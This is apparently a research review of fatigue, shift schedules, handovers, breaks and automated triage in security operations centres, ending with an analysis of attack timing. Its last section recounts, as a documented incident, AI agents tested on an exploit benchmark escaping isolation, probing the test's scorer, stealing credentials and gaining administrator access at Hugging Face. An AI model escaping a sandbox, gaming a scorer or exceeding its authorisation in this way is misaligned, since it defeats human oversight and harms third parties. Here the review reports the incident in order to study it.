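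Four of these studies followed risk through the successive hours of a shift. Apart from a small bump between the second and fifth hours, risk rose faster and faster, and in the twelfth hour it was more than double the average for the first eight. Folkard and Lombardi estimated from this curve that average risk is 13% higher on a ten-hour shift than on an eight-hour one, and 27% higher on a twelve-hour shift. These averages hide most of the rise. Their figures imply that risk is about 1.65 times the average for the first eight hours in the ninth and tenth hours, and about twice that average in the last two hours of a twelve-hour shift.

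Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, applied stricter standards because some of the studies behind such estimates had not been peer reviewed or lacked statistical analysis. In the three studies they judged least open to bias, people who worked more than twelve hours a day had 24% more accidents, injuries and near misses than people who worked eight or fewer (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%). For all shifts longer than eight hours, they found no increase (relative risk 0.93, interval 0.72 to 1.19). That interval includes Folkard and Lombardi's 13% increase for ten-hour shifts, so the two reviews don't contradict each other.

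Matre and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low. When they added five studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate for twelve-hour shifts stayed at 24% more incidents, but the interval ran from 15% fewer to 81% more. Three studies in the review counted errors in hospital care, which are more like missed alerts than injuries are, but all three had a high risk of bias.

Another way to control exposure is to compare people with themselves. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared the days on which hospital employees were injured with other days in the same employees' schedules. The odds of injury were 23% higher on shifts of twelve hours or more, and lasting differences in carefulness or skill between employees can't explain this result. The study is one of the three behind Matre's 24%, so the two figures don't independently confirm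 each other.

The largest effects come from shifts longer than most SOCs would schedule. American medical interns who worked more than 20 hours injured themselves with needles and other sharp objects 61% more often than those who worked fewer than 12. After shifts of 24 hours or more, they had 2.3 times as many car crashes as after shorter ones. An analyst who works through the night on an incident that began at five in the afternoon is in a similar position.

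### Night shifts and successive nights

Folkard and Lombardi also pooled eight data sets from five studies of eight-hour shifts. Compared with the morning shift, risk was 18% higher in the afternoon and 30% higher at night. Risk also rose over successive shifts, more steeply for nights than for days. The table shows the increase relative to the first shift of the same kind.

| | Second shift | Third shift | Fourth shift |
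|---|---|---|---|
| Successive nights (seven studies) | +6% | +17% | +36% |
| Successive days (five studies) | +2% | +7% | +17% |

To compare whole schedules, they proposed an index that adds the separate effects:

risk of a run of shifts = risk of the first shift of that type + change for the number of shifts + change for their length + change for the interval between breaks

By this index, six eight-hour nights carry 44% more risk than a standard week of five eight-hour days. Four ten-hour nights or two twelve-hour nights carry about the same risk as the six eight-hour nights. This equivalence depends on assuming that the effects add up and that the linear trends continue beyond the four nights for which there were data.

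Recent hospital studies complicate the figure for night work. When employees were compared with themselves, their odds of injury were no higher on night shifts than at other times (an odds ratio of 0.98), but were 33% higher on a shift that followed a night shift. In *Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues (2026) used payroll data on 192,711 Danish hospital employees, who had 87,185 injuries over 12 years. They expected permanent night workers to have more injuries than others. After adjusting for age, sex and job type, they found that permanent night workers were injured at about the same rate as permanent day workers, while employees who rotated through days, evenings and nights were injured at a rate 37% higher than permanent night workers.

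Permanent night workers may do better because some of them adapt to the hours, though Nabe-Nielsen's team cite an estimate that only 21% shift their body clocks enough to benefit. It is at least as plausible that people who cope badly with nights move to another schedule, leaving those who cope well. The tasks also differ, and the data include injuries at home. Among nurses alone, the excess for rotating workers was 20%. So an experienced night crew in a SOC may perform better at three in the morning than the pooled industrial figures suggest. A blue team that normally works office hours and stays up for one exercise has not been selected for night work or adapted to it.

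Sleepiness and injuries peak on different nights in a run of night shifts. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 studies that used the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from "extremely alert" to fighting sleep. Sleepiness was highest on the first night and fell on later nights. It rose with hours on shift at night but showed no consistent pattern by day, so the last hours of a twelve-hour night shift are probably harder than those of a twelve-hour day shift.

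Reaction tests show the same improvement. Holme, Moen and colleagues (2026) tested 112 workers at an industrial plant in northern Norway near the end of their first, third and sixth shifts in a run (*Adaptation across consecutive night shifts at 71°N under Arctic summer daylight*). Workers responded to signals as quickly as they could for three minutes, and the researchers counted responses slower than 355 milliseconds as lapses. During the dark season, workers had 87% more lapses at the end of the first night shift than at the end of the first morning shift. By the sixth night, lapses had fallen by about 39% from the first. Average reaction time also improved, from roughly 235 to 228 milliseconds. The drop in lapses matters more, at least for anyone watching a live dashboard, because such a small difference in average speed would hardly affect someone with minutes to judge an alert.

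It isn't clear why injuries increase over the same nights that attention recovers. Physical tiredness may build up while sleepiness eases, or people may take less care as the work becomes familiar. The plants and rotations also differed. Folkard and Lombardi had already observed that models based on alertness could not explain some injury trends. The attention tests are more relevant to watching a screen, so the first night is the most likely low point for that work. They are a poorer guide to how well someone decides whether to close a complicated case.

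### Effects of lost sleep on attention and reasoning

Staying awake for a day or two harms some abilities much more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined results from 70 articles on healthy adults who went without sleep for up to 48 hours, and expressed each effect in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared.

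| Ability | Effect of 24–48 hours awake |
|---|---|
| Simple attention: lapses | −0.76 |
| Simple attention: reaction time | −0.73 |
| Working memory: accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention: accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory: recall | −0.38 |
| Reasoning: accuracy | −0.13 (not significant) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.76 means that a typical score after a night or two awake is worse than about 78% of rested scores. For reasoning, the figure is 55%, close to the 50% that would mean no effect, possibly because interesting problems hold a tired person's attention, while watching a monotonous display takes deliberate effort. A sleepless analyst might explain a suspicious login well when a colleague asks about it, yet fail to notice the next one.

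The reasoning result comes from only 12 sets of data, mostly on standard logic and pattern puzzles. Lim and Dinges left out studies of realistic decision-making because their outcomes varied too much to combine. So the table doesn't show that investigations with several sources and an uncertain answer are unaffected by sleep loss.

A full night without sleep is unusual in shift work, but short nights are common. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst et al., 2024) combined 44 studies in which people had two to six hours to sleep. One such night increased lapses of attention by 0.49 standard deviations and slowed reactions by 0.51. The paper found no significant effect on working memory or on the ability to suppress a response.

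The time between shifts limits how much people can sleep. Researchers call a gap of less than 11 hours a "quick return". *Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off*, a study of healthcare workers, found that quick returns, long shifts and sleepiness from night work were more strongly associated with accidents than the number of day or evening shifts was. Workers reported their own accidents from memory, so these associations could partly reflect who remembers or admits to accidents. Even so, exercise organisers can easily check the gap between shifts. The Norwegian cadets who finished at ten in the evening and resumed at eight had ten hours to travel, eat, wash and sleep, so their three exercise days included two quick returns.

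### What a handover loses and what it gains

Replacing a tired analyst with a rested one should improve attention, but it also interrupts the work. At the end of a shift, an analyst may have three open cases, an unanswered request to a system owner, and a vague suspicion about a server that has twice contacted an unfamiliar address. The ticketing system records the open cases but probably not the suspicion, because the analyst has not yet decided there is anything to report. If the server contacts the address again after the shift change, the incoming analyst sees one odd connection instead of a pattern.

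Analysts leave much of what they know out of tickets. When Kersten and colleagues asked five junior analysts to think aloud, the analysts often relied on implicit knowledge or assumptions and did not consider all the relevant evidence. They also worked differently from one another and switched frequently between screens, which the researchers thought could make their reports inconsistent. A colleague who reads such a report can't easily tell whether the writer found something harmless or never checked it.

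The incoming analyst's ignorance of the previous shift can also help. An analyst who has decided that a burst of logins came from a backup program is likely to read later logins the same way. The next analyst has no earlier decision to defend and may ask why a backup program would use a finance employee's account.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the outgoing analyst has noticed and how much of it reaches the next person. Suppose 100 intrusions are in progress at a shift change. The outgoing analyst suspects 30 of them and has missed or dismissed the other 70. If the outgoing analyst stayed on, they would confirm 80% of the suspected intrusions and 10% of the others. A new analyst would also confirm 80% of the suspected intrusions they were told about, but would catch 20% of everything else by looking afresh.

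| | Suspected intrusions caught | Others caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst carries on | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| New analyst hears about 80% of the suspicions | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| New analyst hears about 40% of the suspicions | 13 | 14 | 27 |

With these invented numbers, changing analysts helps if the outgoing analyst passes on at least 61% of their suspicions. The threshold would be higher if that analyst had suspected more of the intrusions, because the handover could lose more suspicions and the incoming analyst would have fewer intrusions left to discover.

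A more thorough handover can pass on context but weaken the value of a second opinion. If the outgoing analyst wrongly says "ignore the finance logins, it's the backup", the newcomer inherits the mistake along with the context. Passing on the evidence and the checks already made, but leaving the verdict open, would better protect the value of a second opinion, though the handover would take longer to read.

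At most shift changes, the incoming analyst is also better rested, so an improvement after a handover can't be credited to fresh judgement alone. Kersten's team gave each set of alerts to two analysts working independently, which could help separate the effects of rest and fresh judgement. Comparing their answers would show how often one analyst recognises an attack that the other dismisses, with no change in the time of day.

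### The I-PASS hospital studies

The best-measured attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, which trains junior doctors to hand over each patient in a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Hospitals introduce it with workshops, practice sessions, a standard written document and observation of real handovers.

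Starmer and colleagues published the main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They compared 10,740 admissions at nine North American children's hospitals before and after the programme began. Physicians judged whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient, without knowing which period it came from.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
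| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The drop in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine sites. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Non-preventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that staff had simply started recording fewer incidents or that the later patients were healthier. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the programme, so another improvement over the same period could account for some of the fall.

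In an earlier test of a similar programme at one Boston hospital, errors fell further, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. In 2023, Starmer and a larger group reported results from 32 hospitals that treated adults as well as children. Harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%, but the junior doctors reported these events themselves, after being trained in how handovers should be done. The 2023 study is therefore better evidence that the programme can spread to other hospitals than of how much harm it prevents.

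Several parts of I-PASS would suit a SOC. Stating severity first directs the incoming analyst to the most dangerous open case. A contingency plan might be to disconnect the laptop without waiting for approval if a certain account logs in again. If the incoming analyst repeats the main points back, the outgoing analyst can correct misunderstandings before leaving.

The numbers don't transfer to a SOC, however. A ward has a complete list of its patients, but a SOC's list of open cases contains only suspected intrusions, so a structured handover can't pass on an attack that nobody has noticed. Unlike patients, intruders also try to escape notice by looking like ordinary users. Doctors handed over their patients in both periods of the trial, so it compared better handovers with ordinary ones and provides no estimate of what is lost or gained when one person takes over from another.

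Security teams already have a structure of their own that could serve a similar purpose. In earlier research, Kersten and co-workers divided the information about an alert into four types: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what other alerts surround it, how the internal machine normally behaves, and any evidence of an attack. The odds that junior analysts classified an alert correctly rose by 167% when they considered these in order. For an analyst who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that would mean about 86%. A handover note with the same four headings would show the incoming analyst which checks were missing. The research tested the headings as a guide to investigation, so it does not establish whether using them in handover notes would reduce missed attacks.

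### Covering a SOC for 168 hours a week

Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, since a week has 168 hours, and more once holidays, illness and training are counted. A typical team in the SANS survey has two to ten people. On the same hours, a team of ten would average only 2.4 people on duty at a time, and a team of two could not cover the week. Many small teams that describe themselves as round-the-clock must therefore rely for part of the week on an outside provider, on software or on staff who are on call while they sleep.

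The commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied has seven permanent employees. Four of them monitor security and could supply at most 160 hours a week between them, so each semester the SOC recruits two to nine master's students as junior analysts. The students train for two weeks, with theory sessions on investigating alerts, technical skills, and procedures such as escalation and talking to customers, and then work fixed schedules. Handover also matters when a group of students leaves, because they may take with them months of knowledge about noisy machines and recurring alerts.

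The common ways of arranging cover exchange one difficulty for another.

| Arrangement | Changes of responsibility per day | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three eight-hour shifts | 3 | More occasions to lose context |
| Two twelve-hour shifts | 2 | Steeply rising risk in the last four hours, especially at night |
| Teams in different time zones, all working by day | 2 or 3 | Handover at a distance, often in writing |
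| Staffed days, with someone on call at night | 2 | Nobody is watching unless software raises an alarm |

On-call cover is often the cheapest way to cover nights and weekends, when many intruders are active. It affects what defenders can detect, however alert they are. If the software wakes someone only for the most severe alerts, a lesser alert at ten in the evening waits ten hours, until the day shift arrives at eight. An analyst who is called must also wake up, log in and work out the situation without a colleague to ask.

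Thin staffing can have a similar effect in a round-the-clock SOC. If the number of alerts falls by a third overnight but the number of analysts falls by half, each analyst has a third more alerts to handle. A lower detection rate at night could then come from the workload, the body clock or both. Researchers comparing day and night shifts therefore need to record how many analysts were on duty and how many alerts each received, much as the industrial studies had to correct for the number of workers exposed to injury.

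To link missed alerts to an analyst's hour on shift, researchers would also need far more attacks than a SOC normally sees. Kersten's team partly solved this by planting realistic ones. Their 22 attack alerts, each judged by two analysts, produced 44 investigations in which an analyst could wrongly close a real attack. Suppose analysts miss 20% of attack alerts early in a shift and about 25% late in it, a relative increase of 24% borrowed from the injury figures for long shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,200 investigations of attack alerts in each period, even if every result were independent. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40%, which is closer to the rise in injury risk by the twelfth hour, would take only about 80 in each period.

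## Trials of breaks, planted signals and automated triage

To show that a remedy reduces time-on-task decline, researchers need to compare detection late in a shift with and without the remedy. Few have done so. Most trials of breaks, planted signals and automated triage lasted an hour or less, and some report only average performance, so they are weak evidence about the sixth hour of a shift.

### Short rests and changes of task

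Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but a SOC can more easily spare analysts for a few minutes. In 2011 the psychologist Alejandro Lleras proposed that people stay focused if they briefly drop a goal and then take it up again. The Illinois News Bureau reported his advice to take brief breaks during long tasks. Helton and Russell questioned this in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012).

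In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared a rest with a change of task. They had 266 students watch a small oval flash 50 times a minute and press a key when it appeared slightly farther from the centre of the screen than usual. After just under two minutes, one group rested for the same length of time, another watched for the letter O among Ds, and a third continued the original task. Everyone then did the original task for another 53 seconds.

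| | Sensitivity (A') before | Sensitivity (A') after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| No interruption | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Sensitivity rose after a rest. It fell about as much in the group that switched to letters as in the group that carried on, though responses slowed less in the group that switched. A second experiment with 521 students again found the best performance after a rest and the worst with no interruption. But it followed participants for less than two minutes after the interruption, so neither experiment shows how much of the benefit would remain half an hour later.

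A longer test gave a different result for changing tasks. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025), 45 students spent about half an hour pressing a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute landscape film, some did a different mental test for three minutes, and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. The advantage over that group was significant for the change of task (p = 0.042) but not for the film (p = 0.10). However, the groups, of 13 to 17 people each, were too small to show which of the two works better.

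The students' minds also wandered more as the session went on, and neither kind of break reduced this. Their accuracy was 94% shortly before they reported being on task and 89% shortly before they reported being off task. A break may therefore keep scores steady for a quarter of an hour while attention continues to decline.

The two studies suggest that moving a SOC analyst from one live dashboard to another may achieve little, while a rest or a different kind of work is more promising. They don't establish how frequent or long breaks should be. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best structure for breaks as an open question.

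### An hour of airport X-ray screening

CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) quotes the European regulation for airports, under which screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes and then stop for at least ten. The limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the effect of breaks in 2020 with 71 professional screeners. The study is part of Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Each screener judged realistic images of cabin bags for an hour, on two occasions several weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked without breaks. In one session 12.5% of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other 50% did. Screeners had 12 seconds to judge each bag,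 and after every bag with a threat they learned whether they had been right.

Breaks made no difference to detection, which did not fall over the hour in either group. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were still warming up during that time. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which is a reason to give people breaks even if their detection holds up.

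The researchers measured sensitivity with an alternative to d' that allows the two bell curves to have different widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with threats. The researchers estimated it at 0.65, whereas the formula for d' sets it to 1. Suppose a screener grows more cautious, so that the hit rate falls from 80% to 73% and false alarms fall from 10% to 5%. With s at 0.65, d_a stays at 1.99, but d' rises from 2.12 to 2.26, as if the screener had improved. In a task like this, growing caution could raise d' enough to hide a real loss of sensitivity.

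Sawyer and colleagues based their proposal of 30-minute shifts on a single 40-minute experiment in which nobody took a break or worked a shorter watch, so the proposal was untested. The X-ray study did test the remedy, with more people, a longer session and professionals doing something close to their own job. It is also more relevant to working through a queue of alerts, since screeners must judge every bag, much as analysts must judge every alert. Sawyer's result may be more relevant to watching a live display.

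Half-hour shifts would also limit an analyst to finishing one to three serious investigations per shift. If analysts only rested in the half-hours between shifts, covering one position around the clock would take 8.4 people instead of 4.2.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) studied screeners at work in an international airport, rather than in a laboratory, for four months. They asked 22 screeners to work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups detected almost the same share of test images, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled an unusually high number of images per minute. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on.

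Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes. The results for the last part of the hour therefore come from fewer sessions, and perhaps from people who felt fresh enough to continue. The researchers suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. They also cite an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez at an Australian airport, where detection under a heavy load fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. So it may matter more to limit the pace of work than its length.

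In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, screeners worked for four hours. Hits and false alarms were both lower in the fourth hour than in the first, without a significant change in sensitivity. This is the pattern expected if screeners grow more cautious, but the study did not test a remedy.

### Planted threats and their cost

Airports use a remedy aimed at caution called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into about 1 to 4% of the X-ray images of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners receive a message when they detect a planted threat, miss one, or raise an alarm at a bag without one.

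Planted threats should help by making signals more common, so that people need less evidence before reporting one, and because the messages give people a reason to keep trying. The X-ray experiment supports the first mechanism, since hits and false alarms were both higher when half the bags contained threats. After the first 20 minutes, screeners also became more willing to raise an alarm in those sessions and less willing in sessions with fewer threats. They knew the percentages in advance, but the effect developed only with experience. So telling analysts that attacks are likely may work less well than showing them planted ones.

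A policy that suits an airport could overwhelm senior analysts in a SOC with extra false alarms. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of attack alerts and 1% of harmless ones. If planted attacks made the analyst readier to report, without improving sensitivity, an analyst who now escalated 90% of attack alerts would also escalate about 3% of harmless ones. At the 0.01% signal probability that Yang's team measured, each additional attack alert caught would bring about 2,000 additional false escalations. This calculation assumes that the evidence for attack and harmless alerts follows bell curves of equal width, and that no software filters the alerts.

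Planting a convincing attack is also harder in a SOC. A screener needs only the X-ray image, but an analyst checks an alert against other records and would recognize a fake after a few lookups if the logs showed no matching activity. Even at airports, one study found that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

Planted threats also help measure how well screeners perform. Buser analysed four years of records from one airport and found that screeners who detected more planted threats were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items. A reasonably reliable score required about 100 planted images per screener, and more in later years, when detection had improved and screeners differed less from one another.

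If a SOC team of ten handled 1,500 alerts a day and 2% of them were planted, each analyst would see three planted alerts a day and reach 100 after about seven working weeks. That would be enough for one average score per analyst, but measuring detection by hour of shift would take far longer unless the SOC pooled its analysts' results. None of these airport studies compared shifts with planted threats to shifts without them, so there is only indirect evidence that planting prevents a decline over hours.

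### Sensors for a tiring operator

A supervisor could relieve people when sensors show that they are tiring, instead of giving everyone the same breaks. Sawyer and colleagues suggest tracking blinks, blood flow in the brain or electrical brain activity. Average blinking changed across the group in McIntire's experiment, but that doesn't show how accurately a monitor could identify one tired person.

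Results from working conditions are mixed. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on real trains. The drivers drove, spent an hour on a tiring memory task and drove again. Heart rate variability and breathing changed as expected in both settings. Brain activity and blink duration showed no clear pattern, and vibration and poor connections interfered with recording on the trains. The study aimed to find which signals change with fatigue, not to classify drivers as fit or unfit, so it gives no accuracy rate for a working monitor.

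Blink measures have done better with severely sleep-deprived car drivers, where they matched events such as drifting out of lane. They may therefore be more useful for spotting a sleepy analyst at four in the morning than a rested one whose attention is fading in the afternoon. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* found that heart responses during a vigilance task differed greatly from person to person, which group averages concealed. A monitor would probably need a baseline for each analyst.

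Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks an analyst every ten minutes for eight hours, and the analyst's detection has declined at five of the 48 checks. If the monitor recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise about nine alarms, roughly half of them false. If each alarm led to a handover, the SOC would lose context several times a shift for no benefit. A short rest would be less disruptive, but on a night shift with two analysts, one analyst's rest would double the other's work. To justify such a system, researchers would have to show that acting on its alarms catches more attacks than giving the same number of breaks at fixed times.

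### The Microsoft Security Copilot trial

Automated triage is meant to reduce analysts' workload. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Microsoft, November 2025) reports a test of the company's Security Copilot agent for triaging suspicious emails. In the test, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious first. A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved.

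The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Microsoft planted two mistakes in each queue by having the agent clear one malicious email and flag one harmless one. The agent therefore caught 80% of malicious emails, close to its performance in Microsoft's larger tests.

In its headline result, Microsoft estimated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and analysts read only the emails it flags. With the planted mistakes and a higher share of malicious email, the figure is 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from reading fewer harmless emails. No analyst in the trial read only the flagged emails. The aware group read all 25, and Microsoft calculated the gain afterwards by combining their answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

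The trial did not measure how performance changed with time on task. Sessions lasted about 50 to 57 minutes on average (the paper labels its times as seconds, but the figures make sense only as minutes), and the paper does not report results for early and late emails separately. Comparing them would be misleading in the aware and blind groups, because four of the first five emails were malicious but only one of the last 20 was, so a late drop in detection could reflect the rarity of malicious emails as well as tiredness. The control group saw the emails in random order, which would allow a fair comparison. Its 52 analysts judged about 83 malicious emails in the first third of the queue and about 83 in the last third, roughly enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, but not a smaller change.

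### Relief, or a rarer watch

The planted mistakes are the trial's most useful evidence on how automation affects vigilance. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the aware group missed it too, compared with 17% of the control group. The aware group was not significantly more likely to misjudge a harmless email that the agent had wrongly flagged. Aware analysts seem to have relied on the agent mainly when its verdict let them move on. Part of the gap in missed malicious emails could also come from the order of the emails, since the aware group always saw the wrongly cleared one after the first five. Comparing the aware and blind groups would separate the two effects, but for this result the paper reports only comparisons with the control group.

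Whether automation relieves analysts therefore depends on whether they have to read the emails the agent flags or the ones it doesn't. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive, 100 of them malicious, and the agent flags 80 of the malicious ones and 20 harmless ones.

| What the analyst reads | Emails | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without the agent | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Only what the agent flags | 100 | 80 | 80% |
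| Only what the agent clears | 9,900 | 20 | 0.2% |

Analysts who read only the flagged emails have a short queue full of real attacks, which should help them stay attentive. At the trial's detection rates, they would catch about 70 of the 100 attacks, and the 20 that the agent cleared would get through. If they also read the cleared emails, they would catch about 11 more, bringing the total to 81, compared with about 82 for analysts working without the agent. An agent of this quality therefore saves a lot of reading but may not increase the number of attacks caught.

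Staying vigilant is harder when reading the cleared emails than in the original job, because attacks are a fifth as common and the agent has already classified every email as safe. The trial probably understates this difficulty, because one in 20 of its cleared emails was malicious, rather than one in 500. Microsoft is extending the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, where the same question will arise.

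Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, worry that analysts will lose the skill to check automated triage. They recommend giving analysts a representative sample of the alerts it has handled, not only the hardest cases. That would keep analysts familiar with ordinary activity, but if 0.2% of cleared emails were attacks, they would read an average of 500 to find one. A SOC would have to plant attacks among the cleared items throughout the shift to test whether analysts still notice them in the sixth hour.

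## Attack timing in real intrusions

Companies that investigate break-ins often report that most attacks happen outside office hours. Most of the week lies outside office hours, so this would be true even if intruders attacked at random times. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to show whether intruders wait until defenders are tired, few or asleep.

### The base rate for attacks outside office hours

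An organisation with a 40-hour week is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours, so if attacks were spread evenly, about 76% would come when it was closed. The table shows what different shares of out-of-hours attacks would mean after adjusting for the number of hours.

| Share of attacks outside office hours | Hourly rate outside office hours, relative to the rate within them |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.47 |
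| 76% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.8 |

Sixty percent of attacks happen outside office hours, but an hour during office hours is about twice as likely to contain an attack as an hour outside them. Saturday and Sunday make up 48 of the week's 168 hours, so attacks are disproportionately common on weekends only if more than 29% happen then.

If investigators found that 80% of 100 attacks came outside office hours, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 88%, which includes the 76% expected if attacks were spread evenly across the week. They would need more than 400 independent cases to distinguish 80% from 76%. The expected share also depends on what counts as office hours, and falls to 70% for an organisation staffed from eight to six on weekdays.

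Even a clear excess of attacks outside office hours would not show that intruders prefer those hours, because investigators mostly see attacks that got far enough to cause trouble. Suppose one attack begins in every hour of the week, and defenders quickly stop half of those that begin in office hours but only a quarter of the rest. Investigators would then see 20 attacks from office hours and 96 from other hours, so 83% would have begun outside office hours. The intruders in this example had no preference, and the excess came from weaker defence, which could reflect thin staffing, tired analysts or slow paging.

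Intruders' own working hours can also produce an excess of night-time activity. Someone who works from nine to five in a time zone eight hours ahead of the victim is active from one to nine in the morning, the victim's time, without having planned it.

Investigators must also decide which event to time. Ransomware crews may enter a network on a Tuesday afternoon and encrypt its files on Saturday night. A dataset that records the time of encryption shows when the attackers chose to reveal themselves, but it is little help in judging how well analysts would have detected their earlier, less visible activity.

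### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

One of the best-documented recent intrusions spanned several working days and a weekend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI system can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages.

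Early accounts got the scale and timing wrong. breached.company (2026) corrected its own July story, which had described a single agent working for roughly two days over a weekend. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

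Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions, from Thursday 9 July at 02:28 UTC to Monday 13 July at 14:14 UTC. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, from which the hourly rates can be calculated.

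| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5 | 175 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |

The 17,613 actions all belong to one campaign, so they are a single case of when attackers strike. Saturday and Sunday account for 66% of the actions but only 45% of the period, which looks like a strong preference for the weekend and can't be explained by chance. The weekend was not uniformly busy, though. The agents did slightly more per hour on Thursday than on Sunday.

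The agents' circumstances are enough to explain the Saturday peak. OpenAI launched additional batches on 10 and 11 July, and the agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday. Many then stopped early on Sunday, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Traffic on the agents' message board also peaked on Saturday, so the peak is probably not just a result of which logs Hugging Face recovered.

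### Which hours Hugging Face could have noticed

Hugging Face's defenders had less time to detect the intrusion than the 107.8 hours of recorded activity suggest. The company took most of its record from logs on an outside server that the agents had broken into and used as a base. Much of Thursday's activity was on other organisations' systems, where Hugging Face could not have seen it.

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday at 04:38 UTC, according to OpenAI's August incident report. They had uploaded a dataset that made a server return its own configuration, including passwords and access tokens. They ran their first command on a production server at 16:07. At 22:43, according to noze, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters of machines. They downloaded source code early on Monday, and their last recovered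 action came that afternoon, after Hugging Face had cut their access.

The period from the first disclosure to that last action, when Hugging Face could most easily have caught the intruders, lasted 57.6 hours. About 43 of those hours, or three quarters, fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public statement, described the intruders as moving between its clusters "over a weekend", which is fair for this stage but not for the whole campaign.

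These times are in UTC, so the local hour for each defender depended on where they were. When the agents gained administrator access, it was 00:43 on Sunday in Paris and 18:43 on Saturday in New York. An on-call engineer might have been asleep in Paris or at dinner in New York. Without the responders' locations and rotas, the timestamps can't show how late it was for any of them.

### An alert that did not page anyone

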